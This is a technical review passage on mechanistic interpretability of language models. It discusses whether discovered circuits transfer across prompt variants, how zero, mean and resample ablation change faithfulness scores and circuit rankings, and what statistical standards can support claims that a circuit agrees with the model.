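Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. However, 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. All nine sequence-completion pairs transferred both ways, which suggests that changing the prompts doesn't always change the mechanism.

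The best evidence for different mechanisms comes from the seven pairs in which each circuit fails on the other's prompts. Replacing names with letters in IOI produces this result in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scores 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On name prompts, the letter circuit scores 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. Three of the other pairs are marginal, because their smaller shortfall exceeds the noise threshold by two points or less. The threshold also somewhat favors the hypothesis of different mechanisms, because Rai and colleagues resampled only the test prompts and didn't repeat the search on fresh prompts to see how much the circuit itself would change.

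The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two partly overlap. A third possibility is that one circuit is worse overall. In GPT-2 small, the ABBA circuit from EAP-IG scores 0.52 on BABA prompts, far below the BABA circuit's 0.85, so the transfer fails. But the ABBA circuit scores only 0.59 on its own prompts. Its score drops by just 0.07 on BABA prompts, so most of the shortfall comes from its weakness on both kinds of prompt.

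When Rai and colleagues ablated edges directly instead of estimating their effects from gradients, the ABBA circuit scored 0.87 on its own prompts and 0.54 on BABA prompts. This drop fits the finding by Franco and colleagues that name order matters in GPT-2. A reader needs the score on the circuit's own prompts to tell whether a low score on other prompts means the circuit fails to generalize or performs poorly even on its own prompts.

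### Sorting the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before searching for circuits. For each prompt, their method scores every edge and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 99 percent of the total score. It then compresses each prompt's set to 20 numbers and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts. Finally, it runs an ordinary circuit search within each group.

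The grouping method works well on mixtures of different tasks. In all three models, every group contained prompts from only one task, although the method never saw the task labels. Within a task, the results are more mixed. For the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction, the method largely separated the two variants, but only four of the seven pairs gave circuits that clearly specialised in different variants. Random groups gave a visible boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method's groups weren't consistently more informative than random ones.

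Choosing the number of groups is also a problem. On mixtures within a task, the automatic rule gave a median of ten groups when there were only two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues set the number by hand. A researcher with a new dataset wouldn't know what number to set. There is also no established way to assign a new prompt to a group, or to describe a group that matches no obvious feature of the text. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

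A more basic difficulty is that the method groups prompts by which edges matter, on the assumption that different edges indicate a different mechanism.

### Rare words and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on a copying task. The model reads five random words, then a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The rule is the same whatever the words are. Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were in the models' training text. They used four frequency bands and a control set that mixed the bands, and ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions. They did this on five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

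Comparing edges alone would suggest that the models handle rare and common words differently. In the largest model, only 15.4 percent of the edges that appeared in any condition appeared in all of them. Circuits for rarer words were larger in four of the five models. They also transferred better. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands were 92.1 percent accurate on the two more common bands, compared with only 71.7 percent in the other direction. This looks a lot like the one-way transfer that Rai and colleagues found.

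But circuits from the same band also differ a great deal. In the largest model, their average Jaccard index is 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Most of the differences therefore come from repeating the search on new prompts rather than from word frequency.

Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing edges do by adding the extra edges from one band's circuit to the edges common to all conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 points on the others. Across models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the same band. Edges specialised for rare words should have helped much less with common ones. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

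In another test, they took the model's internal state at the last position of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time, and swaps between prompts from the same band gave almost the same result. The swap worked best late in the network, at layer 11 of 12 in one model, by which time the model has probably found the answer. The test therefore shows that the answer has an interchangeable form, but not that the model reached it in the same way for both prompts. The result with the added edges is more direct evidence on that question.

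The circuits aren't perfectly interchangeable. Each band's extra edges helped that band by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than they helped other bands. This difference was statistically reliable in all five models but disappeared under other forms of ablation. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with 94 to 99 percent of the benefit carrying over between bands.

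### Would the tests have noticed a real difference?

A negative result is informative only if the method could have given a positive one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two known rules. Depending on a cue at the start of each prompt, the model must either copy a token from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training.

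Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying and spared the memorised answers, while removing the MLPs did the reverse. These results established, before any search for circuits began, that the two rules used different parts of the network.

The same procedure then found the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, and the edges particular to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the tests can detect two mechanisms that are cleanly separated in a small network, but it is less clear whether they would detect two that share many components in a large pretrained model.

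The outcome also depends on how strictly researchers enforce the circuit's boundary. If a circuit contains one edge out of an attention head, a strict evaluation keeps only that edge. Many studies use a looser rule and keep all of the head's outgoing edges, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues compared the two rules on the edges common to all conditions. The looser rule raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, where accuracy went from roughly 12 percent to 97 percent. Under the looser rule, a circuit can appear to transfer because the evaluation restores edges missing from the circuit.

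### What a transfer test can decide

A researcher may take one circuit for one mechanism when it contains several, as in the mixtures of Rai and colleagues. A high faithfulness score doesn't rule this out. The researcher may also make the opposite error and take several circuits for several mechanisms when they are different selections from the same mechanism, as in the copying experiments. Many different circuits can satisfy the same criterion, so a low Jaccard index between them doesn't establish that there are several mechanisms.

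The two papers are compatible because Rai and colleagues changed the form of the prompts, including the number of people and the position of the answer, while Makou and colleagues kept the form and changed the words. Their results agree where the tasks are most alike, since sequence completion is also a copying task and all its variants transferred. Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between some templates for subject-verb agreement, but this result is harder to interpret because Makou and colleagues showed that overlap is unreliable evidence. Running each circuit on the other group's prompts would be more informative.

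If each circuit works well on its own inputs but fails on the other set, this suggests that the model relies on different connections for the two sets. A single circuit could still cover both, as the mixed circuits do for addition and entity binding, so finding a joint circuit is no evidence of a shared mechanism.

Success in both directions is more ambiguous, partly because circuits can share parts that have little to do with the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built circuits out of whole attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. With circuits from EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. If circuits for unrelated tasks have this much in common, two circuits for variants of one task could transfer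 partly because both contain components that the model uses for many tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons recurred from one prompt to the next.

The other reason is that a transfer test can only detect a difference in mechanism between the groups the researcher chose to compare. Suppose a model handles IOI one way for common names and another way for rare names, and a researcher splits the prompts by name order. Each half contains common and rare names, so the circuit found for each half includes both mechanisms, and the two circuits transfer perfectly. The copying experiments are therefore good evidence that word frequency doesn't separate two mechanisms in these models, but they can't rule out that some other feature of the prompts does.

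Transfer tests can support or undermine a proposed boundary, but they can't show how many mechanisms there are. To learn that, researchers need to find out what the parts do. For instance, they can remove one group of components and check that the model fails on some prompts but not others, as Makou and colleagues did before their control experiment.

Wu and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. Rai and colleagues similarly want the model's computation to determine how far a circuit claim extends. This aim is attractive, but it requires a reliable test for whether two prompts use the same mechanism, and overlapping edges don't provide one. It also risks making the claim true by definition, since the circuit would be said to explain only the inputs that engage it. An explicit distribution or a declared domain may group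 inputs that the model handles differently, or separate inputs that it handles the same way, but it lets a reader decide whether the claim covers a new prompt before running the model on it.

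## How the choice of ablation changes the task

Running a circuit on chosen inputs also requires choosing values to replace the activations of the components outside it. These values can be zeros, averages or activations from another prompt. Each choice removes different information, so the same circuit can pass a test with one and fail it with another.

### Constant and varying information

Suppose a model adds the outputs of two components. One outputs x, which is 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half. The other always outputs b, which is 10. The model computes

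$$f(x) = x + b$$

so its output is 11 or 13. Take a prompt on which x is 1 and the output is 11, and replace one component at a time:

| Component replaced | Output with zero | Output with the mean | Output with the activation from a prompt where x is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that outputs x | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| The one that outputs b | 1 | 11 | 11 |

The component that outputs b has an activation of 10 on every prompt, so its average is also 10. Replacing it by mean or resample ablation therefore doesn't change the output, and the smallest circuit that matches the model contains only the component that outputs x. Zero ablation of the same component changes the output from 11 to 1, so the smallest matching circuit is the whole model.

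Both results are correct. An explanation of why the output is 11 rather than close to zero has to include b, which supplies most of that value. But b is irrelevant to why the output is 11 on this prompt and 13 on another. In IOI, b corresponds to the fact that a name comes next, and x corresponds to which name it is.

Which information counts as constant depends on the reference prompts. If b were 10 in English and 0 in French, an average over both languages would be 5, and the replacement would no longer indicate the language. This is why Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts, in which no name repeats. They also averaged only within a template, because the same position can hold a subject in one template and a verb in another. Averaging across templates would have blurred grammatical information they wanted to keep. A description of the ablation is therefore incomplete unless it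 specifies the reference prompts.

The table also shows that averaging gives 12, which is halfway between the two possible outputs, while resampling gives 13, which is the right output for a different prompt. So resampling replaces the correct information with incorrect information, rather than just removing it.

Miller and colleagues found a clear example in a published circuit that Pythia-2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the entire model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they resampled its activations from prompts about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, and neither was the published circuit. The original researchers were only trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this doesn't refute them. But a reader who saw only the circuit's 0 percent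 accuracy might conclude that it does nothing, when it may be too weak to overcome a signal for the wrong sport.

### A compiled model with two correct circuits

When two ablations give different results in a trained language model, it is hard to tell whether they measure different things or whether one of the results is misleading. Miller and colleagues therefore used a model whose workings are fully known. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that converts short programs into the weights of a small transformer. One such program, which circuit researchers call X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of tokens so far that are "x".

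For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. In the compiled model, an MLP first marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. An attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. The head needs the marks, which come from the MLP, and each token's position, which comes directly from the input.

We can test whether the direct edge from the input to the head belongs in the circuit by resampling it with activations from another input of the same length, such as z, w, w, y, x. The head uses this edge only for the tokens' positions, which are the same in both inputs, so the output doesn't change and the edge is unnecessary. Resampling the edge from the MLP does change the output, because the marks become 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

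Under zero ablation, by contrast, the direct edge is necessary, because the ablation removes the positions along with everything else the edge carries. The head then has nothing to separate earlier tokens from later ones. If it averaged the marks over the whole input, for instance, it would output 0.4 everywhere.

This difference had already caused some confusion. Conmy and colleagues used X-Proportion to test whether ACDC and two other search methods could recover a known circuit. ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from other inputs, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Miller and colleagues found that this happened because the reference circuit listed the edges that zero ablation requires. They adapted the other two methods to work on edges, as ACDC does. All three methods then scored perfectly when compared against the edges that resampling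 requires.

Two different circuits are correct here, even though the program is known and everyone agrees that the head reads positions from the input. The choice between them depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until researchers also specify the ablation and the metric.

### Six choices in one experiment

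The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify. The table shows all six for the 26-head IOI circuit and the published Docstring circuit.

| Choice | Options | IOI circuit | Docstring circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or learned features | Heads | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes | Nodes |
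| Value | Zero, mean, resampled activation, or noise | Mean | Resampled |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit specifies | Specified | All |
| Direction | Damage a run on the original prompt, or repair a run on a corrupted one | Damage | Repair |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside | The circuit |

The two evaluations differ in four of the six choices, though both test whether a circuit accounts for the model's behavior. The differences in the last two rows affect which edges can carry the original signal. For IOI, the researchers ran the original prompt and damaged everything outside the circuit. For Docstring, they ran a corrupted prompt and restored the circuit's activations from the original. A restored head sends its output to every later component, including those outside the circuit, so the Docstring method lets the original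 signal travel along edges outside the claimed circuit. Damaging all of those edges on the original prompt blocks these routes.

In the original evaluation, the IOI circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's average logit difference. Miller and colleagues reran the evaluation with nodes or edges, means or resampled activations, and specified or all token positions. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating nodes. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, although the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Ablating at every position lowered the scores again. Some combinations came out above 100 percent, and others below 0, where the circuit favours the wrong name. (Part of the rise above 87 percent comes from averaging the percentages prompt by prompt.)

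Wang and colleagues averaged over roughly seven ABC reference prompts per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score keeps rising as the reference set grows. This fits the lower scores under resampling, which amounts to averaging over a single prompt. An average over few prompts probably still carries traces of their particular names that interfere with the circuit.

Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should ablate edges, and that those who specify token positions should ablate by position. Wang and colleagues specified both edges and positions. This is awkward for the IOI circuit, because the combination that best represents their hypothesis has a median score well over 100 percent, while the 87 percent comes from a looser test.

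The right replacement value depends on what the researcher wants to explain. According to Miller and colleagues, someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name should use zeros, and someone who takes it for granted that the output will be a name should use means. This advice is sound but incomplete, because a component can matter under zero ablation for two reasons. It may carry constant information that the task needs, such as the fact that a name comes next, or later components may depend on its usual output in a way that has little to do with the task, so that a zero breaks them. Zero ablation can't distinguish these reasons on its own, and Wang and colleagues found its results noisy.

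### How much the choice matters in practice

Researchers have not settled on one ablation since then. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes substituting activations from a matched, corrupted prompt as the standard setting. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead replaces everything outside the circuit with its average over a dataset, and its formulas use the same dataset for the average and the test. If all the prompts in that dataset come from one task, this brings back the problem the ABC prompts were meant to avoid.

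*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) replaces ablated activations with their averages over the model's general training data. Very little is constant across all kinds of text, so these averages contain hardly anything specific to the task. The paper reports that this gives much more complete circuits than patching from a matched prompt. This is to be expected, because a matched prompt supplies everything that the two prompts share.

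The paper also discusses objections that causal scrubbing researchers have raised to using averages. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that replaces activations only with those from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. An average can put the network into a state that no input produces. For example, if a component always outputs 1 or −1, its average may be 0, and later components may respond to that unpredictably. Averaging also removes variation that the rest of the model may depend on. The paper uses averages despite these drawbacks, because even one of the two conditions of causal scrubbing proved much harder to satisfy.

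*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) finds that mean ablation tends to give higher faithfulness than zero ablation on Greater-Than and Docstring, but about the same on IOI. IOI may differ because it is usually scored by the logit difference, which is insensitive to whether the model predicts that a name comes next. The output projection can therefore hide some of what an ablation removes.

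Li and Subramani provide the best evidence that the choice of ablation can be unimportant. They removed circuits made of attention heads and MLPs and left the rest of the model running. Across combinations of tasks and circuits, the drop in accuracy under zero ablation correlated at 0.97 with the drop under mean ablation, and their main conclusions held under both.

Removing a circuit, though, replaces only a small part of the network, while testing whether a circuit is sufficient replaces nearly all of it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) studies extra training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges, and it tests the resulting circuits by resampling. Under mean ablation instead, Docstring circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B have an accuracy of 0, but one for Llama-3.2-1B still scores 0.92. The circuits that still work after a change of ablation generally keep most of the model's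 edges. This suggests that the smaller a circuit is, the more its success depends on the values that replace the rest of the network. *Circuit Condensation* therefore limits its claims to the ablation it used.

### When the score is higher for the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, so it matters whether changing the ablation changes the ranking. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit would have an obvious advantage.

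They gave every circuit two scores. The faithfulness score, F, is the negative of the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, so higher is better. They computed it on 100 prompts under zero, mean or resample ablation. The other score, Q, is meant to capture how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. It is the proportion of answers on which the circuit and the model agree, except on Greater-Than, where any year later than the start year counts as correct. They computed Q on 100 different prompts, always with resample ablation, and took the replacement activations for each test prompt from three other prompts, called donors.

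In each pair, B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the one with the lower Q. Geng and colleagues call the pair misranked under ablation a if

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F_a(W) > F_a(B)$$

Four of the fourteen tasks they used have published circuits in pretrained language models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and three-letter acronyms. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small, partly artificial transformers with known mechanisms.

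In an experiment without a search algorithm, Geng and colleagues took each known or published circuit and swapped some of its components for others, from a single component up to three quarters of them. Under resampling, the score misranked some pairs of edited circuits in all fourteen tasks, at rates of 0.7 to 16.3 percent. On Greater-Than, the rate was 4.4 percent under resampling and 53.4 percent under zero ablation, which is slightly worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit's Q was 25.5 percentage points lower on average. On IOI, mean ablation was worse than zero ablation, with 24.7 percent of pairs misranked compared with 19.5 percent.

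They then compared circuits that search methods had found. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a method that learns which edges to keep, 30 times each on every task and cut every result to the size of the known or published circuit. These are the misranking rates for the four language-model tasks:

| Search method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
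| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Even under resampling, the faithfulness score misranked 13.2 to 24.4 percent of the pairs. In each case the search had already found the circuit with the higher Q, but a researcher who trusted the score would have discarded it.

Geng and colleagues attribute this to what they call context distortion. A circuit's remaining components still receive input from the ones the researcher replaced, so they compute under different conditions than in the intact model. A circuit can therefore score well because it happens to work under those conditions.

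To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs from the search results, each misranked on both sets of prompts and differing in Q by at least half a percentage point. They kept the circuits unchanged but restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact model on the same prompt. For each pair they tried up to 50 selections of signals to restore, ten at each of five sizes. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection made the faithfulness score higher for B on both sets of prompts. These 96 included 49 of the 50 pairs misranked under resampling. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

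### What "better" means in this comparison

Q is also a faithfulness score with its own specification, since it uses resampling and compares answers. When F uses zeros, the two scores may disagree because they measure different things. Geng and colleagues instead present misranking as an error in the faithfulness score, which should have ranked the better circuit higher.

Suppose a circuit for the model that computes x + b may contain only one of the two components. Under zero ablation, the circuit with x outputs 1 or 3 where the model outputs 11 or 13, so it is off by 10. The circuit with b always outputs 10 and is off by 1 or 3, so it scores better. If the researcher instead resamples from a prompt with the other value of x, the circuit with x is exactly right and the circuit with b is off by 2. By the definition above, zero ablation misranks this pair, but both scores are correct measures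 of different things. This kind of conflict could explain most of the jump on Greater-Than from 4.4 to 53.4 percent.

This explanation doesn't apply when F and Q both use resampling, but the scores still differ in their output projections, because F compares whole distributions and Q compares only answers. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores may not give the same ranking.

Many of the reversals are also small. With 100 test prompts and three donors each, one answer changes Q by a third of a percentage point on most of the language-model tasks. Among the search results for these tasks, the median difference in Q between circuits misranked under resampling was 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300. A new set of test prompts could easily reverse the order of such a pair. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more. Those 36 make up about 0.7 percent of all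 the pairs compared, whereas the corresponding figure under zero ablation is 9.5 percent.

Docstring gives another reason to be careful with Q. By this measure, the published circuit agrees with the model on only 34 percent of answers. The circuit may simply be poor, but Miller and colleagues found that it does significantly better under mean ablation than under resample ablation when the test is on edges, as it is here, so the low score may partly reflect the choice of ablation.

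The restoration experiment's result of 96 out of 100 is less conclusive than it seems. If every attempt had an even chance of reversing a ranking, ten attempts would almost always produce at least one reversal, and Geng and colleagues allowed 50. Checking on separate prompts rules out reversals that depend on particular prompts, but it doesn't show that the model's own signals push the ranking in the right direction. It would help to run the same search on pairs that the score already ranks correctly and count how many become misranked. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, and they point out that a restored signal may supply information that the circuit would never compute itself. The experiment does show that rankings can depend on a small number of signals from outside the circuit.

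The tasks with known mechanisms provide the best reply to these doubts. On all ten, the known circuit scores between 97 and 100 percent on Q, and Q generally falls as Geng and colleagues replace more of that circuit. So Q does seem to track something real, while faithfulness under zero ablation sometimes doesn't. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues made 30 circuits by replacing three quarters of the known mechanism. These circuits agreed with the model on about 11 percent of answers on average, compared with 99.9 percent for the known circuit. Yet all 30 had higher faithfulness scores than the known circuit under zero ablation, while none did under resampling.

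Treating the ablation as part of the question doesn't make every question worth asking, and that result is hard to defend as a sensible answer to a different one. X-Proportion shows that even a fully known program can have a larger correct circuit under zero ablation, but it doesn't show that most of the program can be removed. More likely, no circuit of this size works when everything else is set to zero, so the score is comparing broken networks.

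Some large reversals also occur when the ablations match. Among the edited circuits for the four language-model tasks, 333 pairs that differed in Q by at least 5 points were misranked under resampling. Changing the metric does not solve the problem. Among pairs from the searches on these tasks, the logit difference misranks 16.4 percent under resampling, the probability difference 17.6 percent and the KL divergence 18.0 percent. Sometimes all three metrics give the worse circuit the higher score.

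The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Geng and colleagues draw. Zero ablation is a poor way to choose between small circuits if the goal is to match the model's answers under resampling. When both scores use resampling, a circuit with a higher faithfulness score can still match fewer of the model's answers, but the difference is usually very small. Neither result measures how well a score reflects the true mechanism, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism.

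It is hard to see how a measure could avoid ablation altogether, though one that did would settle more. In the intact model, the circuit's components and all the others contribute to a single output, so the circuit has no separate output to compare with it. Any test of the circuit alone has to replace the other components with something, and Geng and colleagues leave open how to do that without distorting what the circuit computes.

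## Agreement on average and agreement on every input

After choosing an ablation, a researcher making a circuit claim still has to decide what counts as agreement. At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, the 26-head IOI circuit and GPT-2 small choose different names on roughly 1,250 of 100,000 prompts, and the model is wrong on about 750 of those. The circuit therefore meets a standard of at least 98 percent agreement with the model, but not a standard of agreement on every prompt.

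### Five kinds of agreement

Let d_M(x) be the model's logit difference on prompt x and d_C(x) the circuit's. Each relation in the table allows the circuit to differ from the model in some way, and the last column gives an example of such a difference. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Relation | What it requires | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Matching averages | The two average scores are equal | Model scores 4 and 1, circuit scores 1 and 4 |
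| Small average distance | The average gap between the scores is at most 0.02 | No gap on 999 prompts, a gap of 20 on one |
| Agreement on a share | Same choice on at least 98% of inputs | Opposite choices on the other 2% |
| Agreement on every input | Same choice on every input in the domain | Model scores 10, circuit scores 0.1 |
| Tolerance on every input | A gap of at most 0.1 on every input in the domain | Model scores 0.05, circuit scores −0.05 |

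The three relations that concern scores form a chain:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[d_C] - \mathbb{E}[d_M]\,\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,|d_C - d_M| \;\le\; \max_x |d_C(x) - d_M(x)|$$

A tolerance limits the largest distance on any input, so it also limits the average distance, which in turn limits the difference between the averages. The first two rows of the table show that neither implication holds in reverse.

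For choices, a circuit that agrees with the model on every input also agrees on any share of them, but agreement on a share doesn't imply agreement on every input. The last two rows show that matching the model's scores and matching its choices are largely separate. A circuit can make every choice the model makes with very different scores, or stay within 0.1 of the model's scores on every input and make the opposite choice every time.

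The average distance limits how many prompts can have a large distance. If the average is 0.1, the distance can be 1 or more on at most 10 percent of prompts, since a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.1. If the model also prefers one name by more than 1 logit on 95 percent of prompts, the circuit can make a different choice on at most 15 percent.

### When a tolerance protects the choice

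A tolerance guarantees the same choice if it is small enough compared with the model's margin, which is the gap between its two highest candidate logits. Let a be the model's top candidate, b any other candidate and γ the margin. Suppose that every candidate's logit differs between circuit and model by less than γ/2. Then

$$z_C(a) \;>\; z_M(a) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2} \;\ge\; z_M(b) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} \;>\; z_C(b)$$

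The middle step holds because a leads b by at least γ in the model, so the circuit still ranks a above every other candidate. The limit is half the margin because the top candidate may fall while the runner-up rises, and they tie if each moves by exactly γ/2.

The choice can also stay the same when logits change by more than half the margin. In the earlier three-word example, the model's logits for Mary and John were 5 and 2, so half the margin was 1.5. The circuit lowered both logits by 2, but Mary still led by 3. With two candidates, only the difference between their logits matters, and the choice stays the same as long as that difference changes by less than the margin.

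To guarantee the same choice across a whole domain, each of the circuit's logits must differ from the model's by less than half the smallest margin in the domain. This is demanding for IOI. GPT-2 small prefers the right name on most prompts and the wrong one on a few, so it probably has almost no preference on some. A tolerance of 0.2 logits per name doesn't guarantee the same choice on prompts where the margin is 0.4 or less. A researcher can leave such prompts out of the domain, provided the claim states the cutoff.

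### Two ways to average a percentage

Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The percentage of the model's score that the circuit recovers depends on whether the researcher averages first or divides first:

$$\frac{(2+2)/2}{(4+1)/2} = 80\% \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{4} + \frac{2}{1}\right) = 125\%$$

The first calculation, the ratio of means, puts the circuit a fifth below the model, while the second, the mean of ratios, puts it a quarter above. They differ because the ratio of means weights each prompt in proportion to the model's score on it, so the prompt with 50 percent recovery counts four times as much as the one with 200 percent.

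The original 87 percent for the IOI circuit is a ratio of means. Miller and colleagues kept the same kind of ablation but calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged them, which gave a substantially higher result. The percentages also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent. They argue that a good circuit's scores should vary little, because otherwise very high and very low scores may be canceling out in the average.

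Wu and colleagues trace most of the extreme percentages to small denominators and consider the spread largely harmless. To test whether averaging over prompts caused the spread, they searched for a separate circuit for each subject-verb agreement prompt, but the percentages still varied greatly. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on the prompts with small denominators.

They therefore recommend the ratio of means, which gives such prompts little weight. It also suits the usual search methods, which add up each edge's importance over all prompts before choosing the circuit.

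Small denominators explain the outliers better than they explain the range of the middle half, because the middle half excludes outliers. Whether the outliers are harmless also depends on the claim, since prompts with small scores matter little to the average logit difference but a great deal to which name the circuit chooses. For example, if the model scores 0.1 and the circuit scores −0.2, the gap is only 0.3 logits, but the circuit has chosen the other name.

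The ratio of means is also flawed, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A circuit that scored 1 and 4 where the model scored 4 and 1 would get 100 percent. The average distance between their scores is 3 logits in that case and 1.5 in the original example. Average distance is worth reporting alongside any percentage because it involves no division and errors can't cancel.

### What a sample of prompts can support

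If a circuit disagrees with the model on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n random prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 prompts and a share of 0.3 percent, the chance is about 5 percent. So a researcher who finds no disagreement in 1,000 random prompts can say with 95 percent confidence that the share is below 0.3 percent. In a domain of a million equally common prompts, the circuit could still disagree with the model on almost 3,000.

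*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes a formal test of whether circuit and model are equivalent. The reasoning is that two equally good systems should outscore each other about equally often. The hypothesis under test is

$$\big|\Pr(\text{circuit outscores model}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big| < 0.1$$

The IOI circuit fails the test, outscoring GPT-2 small on 24 percent of inputs. Three other circuits also fail. The figures were 10 percent for the Docstring circuit, 7 percent for Greater-Than, and 3 percent for a circuit that continues repeated text.

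Failing the test is less serious than it sounds, because the test ignores how large the differences are. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 10 above on half of the prompts and 10 below on the rest passes. The test can't be applied to a perfect copy, which never outscores the original, so the paper gives no figures for its two compiled models.

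Passing isn't strong evidence either, because the test assumes equivalence until the data contradict it. With only ten prompts, a circuit that outscored the model on two would pass, with a p-value of about 0.18. The paper acknowledges that it did not study how often the test misses a real difference. A researcher who wants evidence of agreement should instead assume that the circuit and model differ by more than the tolerance, and see whether the data rule that out.

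The same paper also compares each circuit with random ones, using the average distance between a circuit's scores and the model's. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly closer to the model than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. They are therefore very unlikely to be arbitrary selections, though a circuit can be closer to the model than random circuits are and still be far from it.

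These tests take the circuit as given, but the circuit itself depends on a sample. In 2025, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found that EAP-IG returns significantly different circuits when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution. A narrow error bound on one circuit's score therefore doesn't mean that a second search would find the same circuit. Wu and colleagues built on this work and reduced the variation by changing how the search scores edges. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in small steps and weights every step equally, whereas their method weights each step by how much the activation on the edge changes. Circuits from different samples then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

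### Error bounds that survive repeated checking

Researchers also tend to look at results as they come in and stop when the evidence seems good enough. This invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, because every look is another chance to be misled by a lucky run. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with confidence sequences, which give an interval for every sample size. With 95 percent probability, all of these intervals contain the true average.

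For scores between 0 and 1, a standard interval that allows an error probability δ extends this far on either side of the sample average:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 prompts, this is 0.030. The simplest confidence sequence splits the 5 percent among all possible sample sizes, so that size n gets

$$\delta_n = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These shares add up to 0.05. Using the share for 2,000 prompts in the first formula gives 0.070, so being able to stop at any time more than doubles the uncertainty.

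A second method gives much narrower intervals. It uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the average, starting with one dollar and betting on whether the next score will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5 percent. The method therefore rejects every value against which the gambler reaches 20 dollars. When the scores vary little, it rejects wrong values quickly. In Asiaee's IOI experiment, the uncertainty after 2,000 prompts was only about 0.005.

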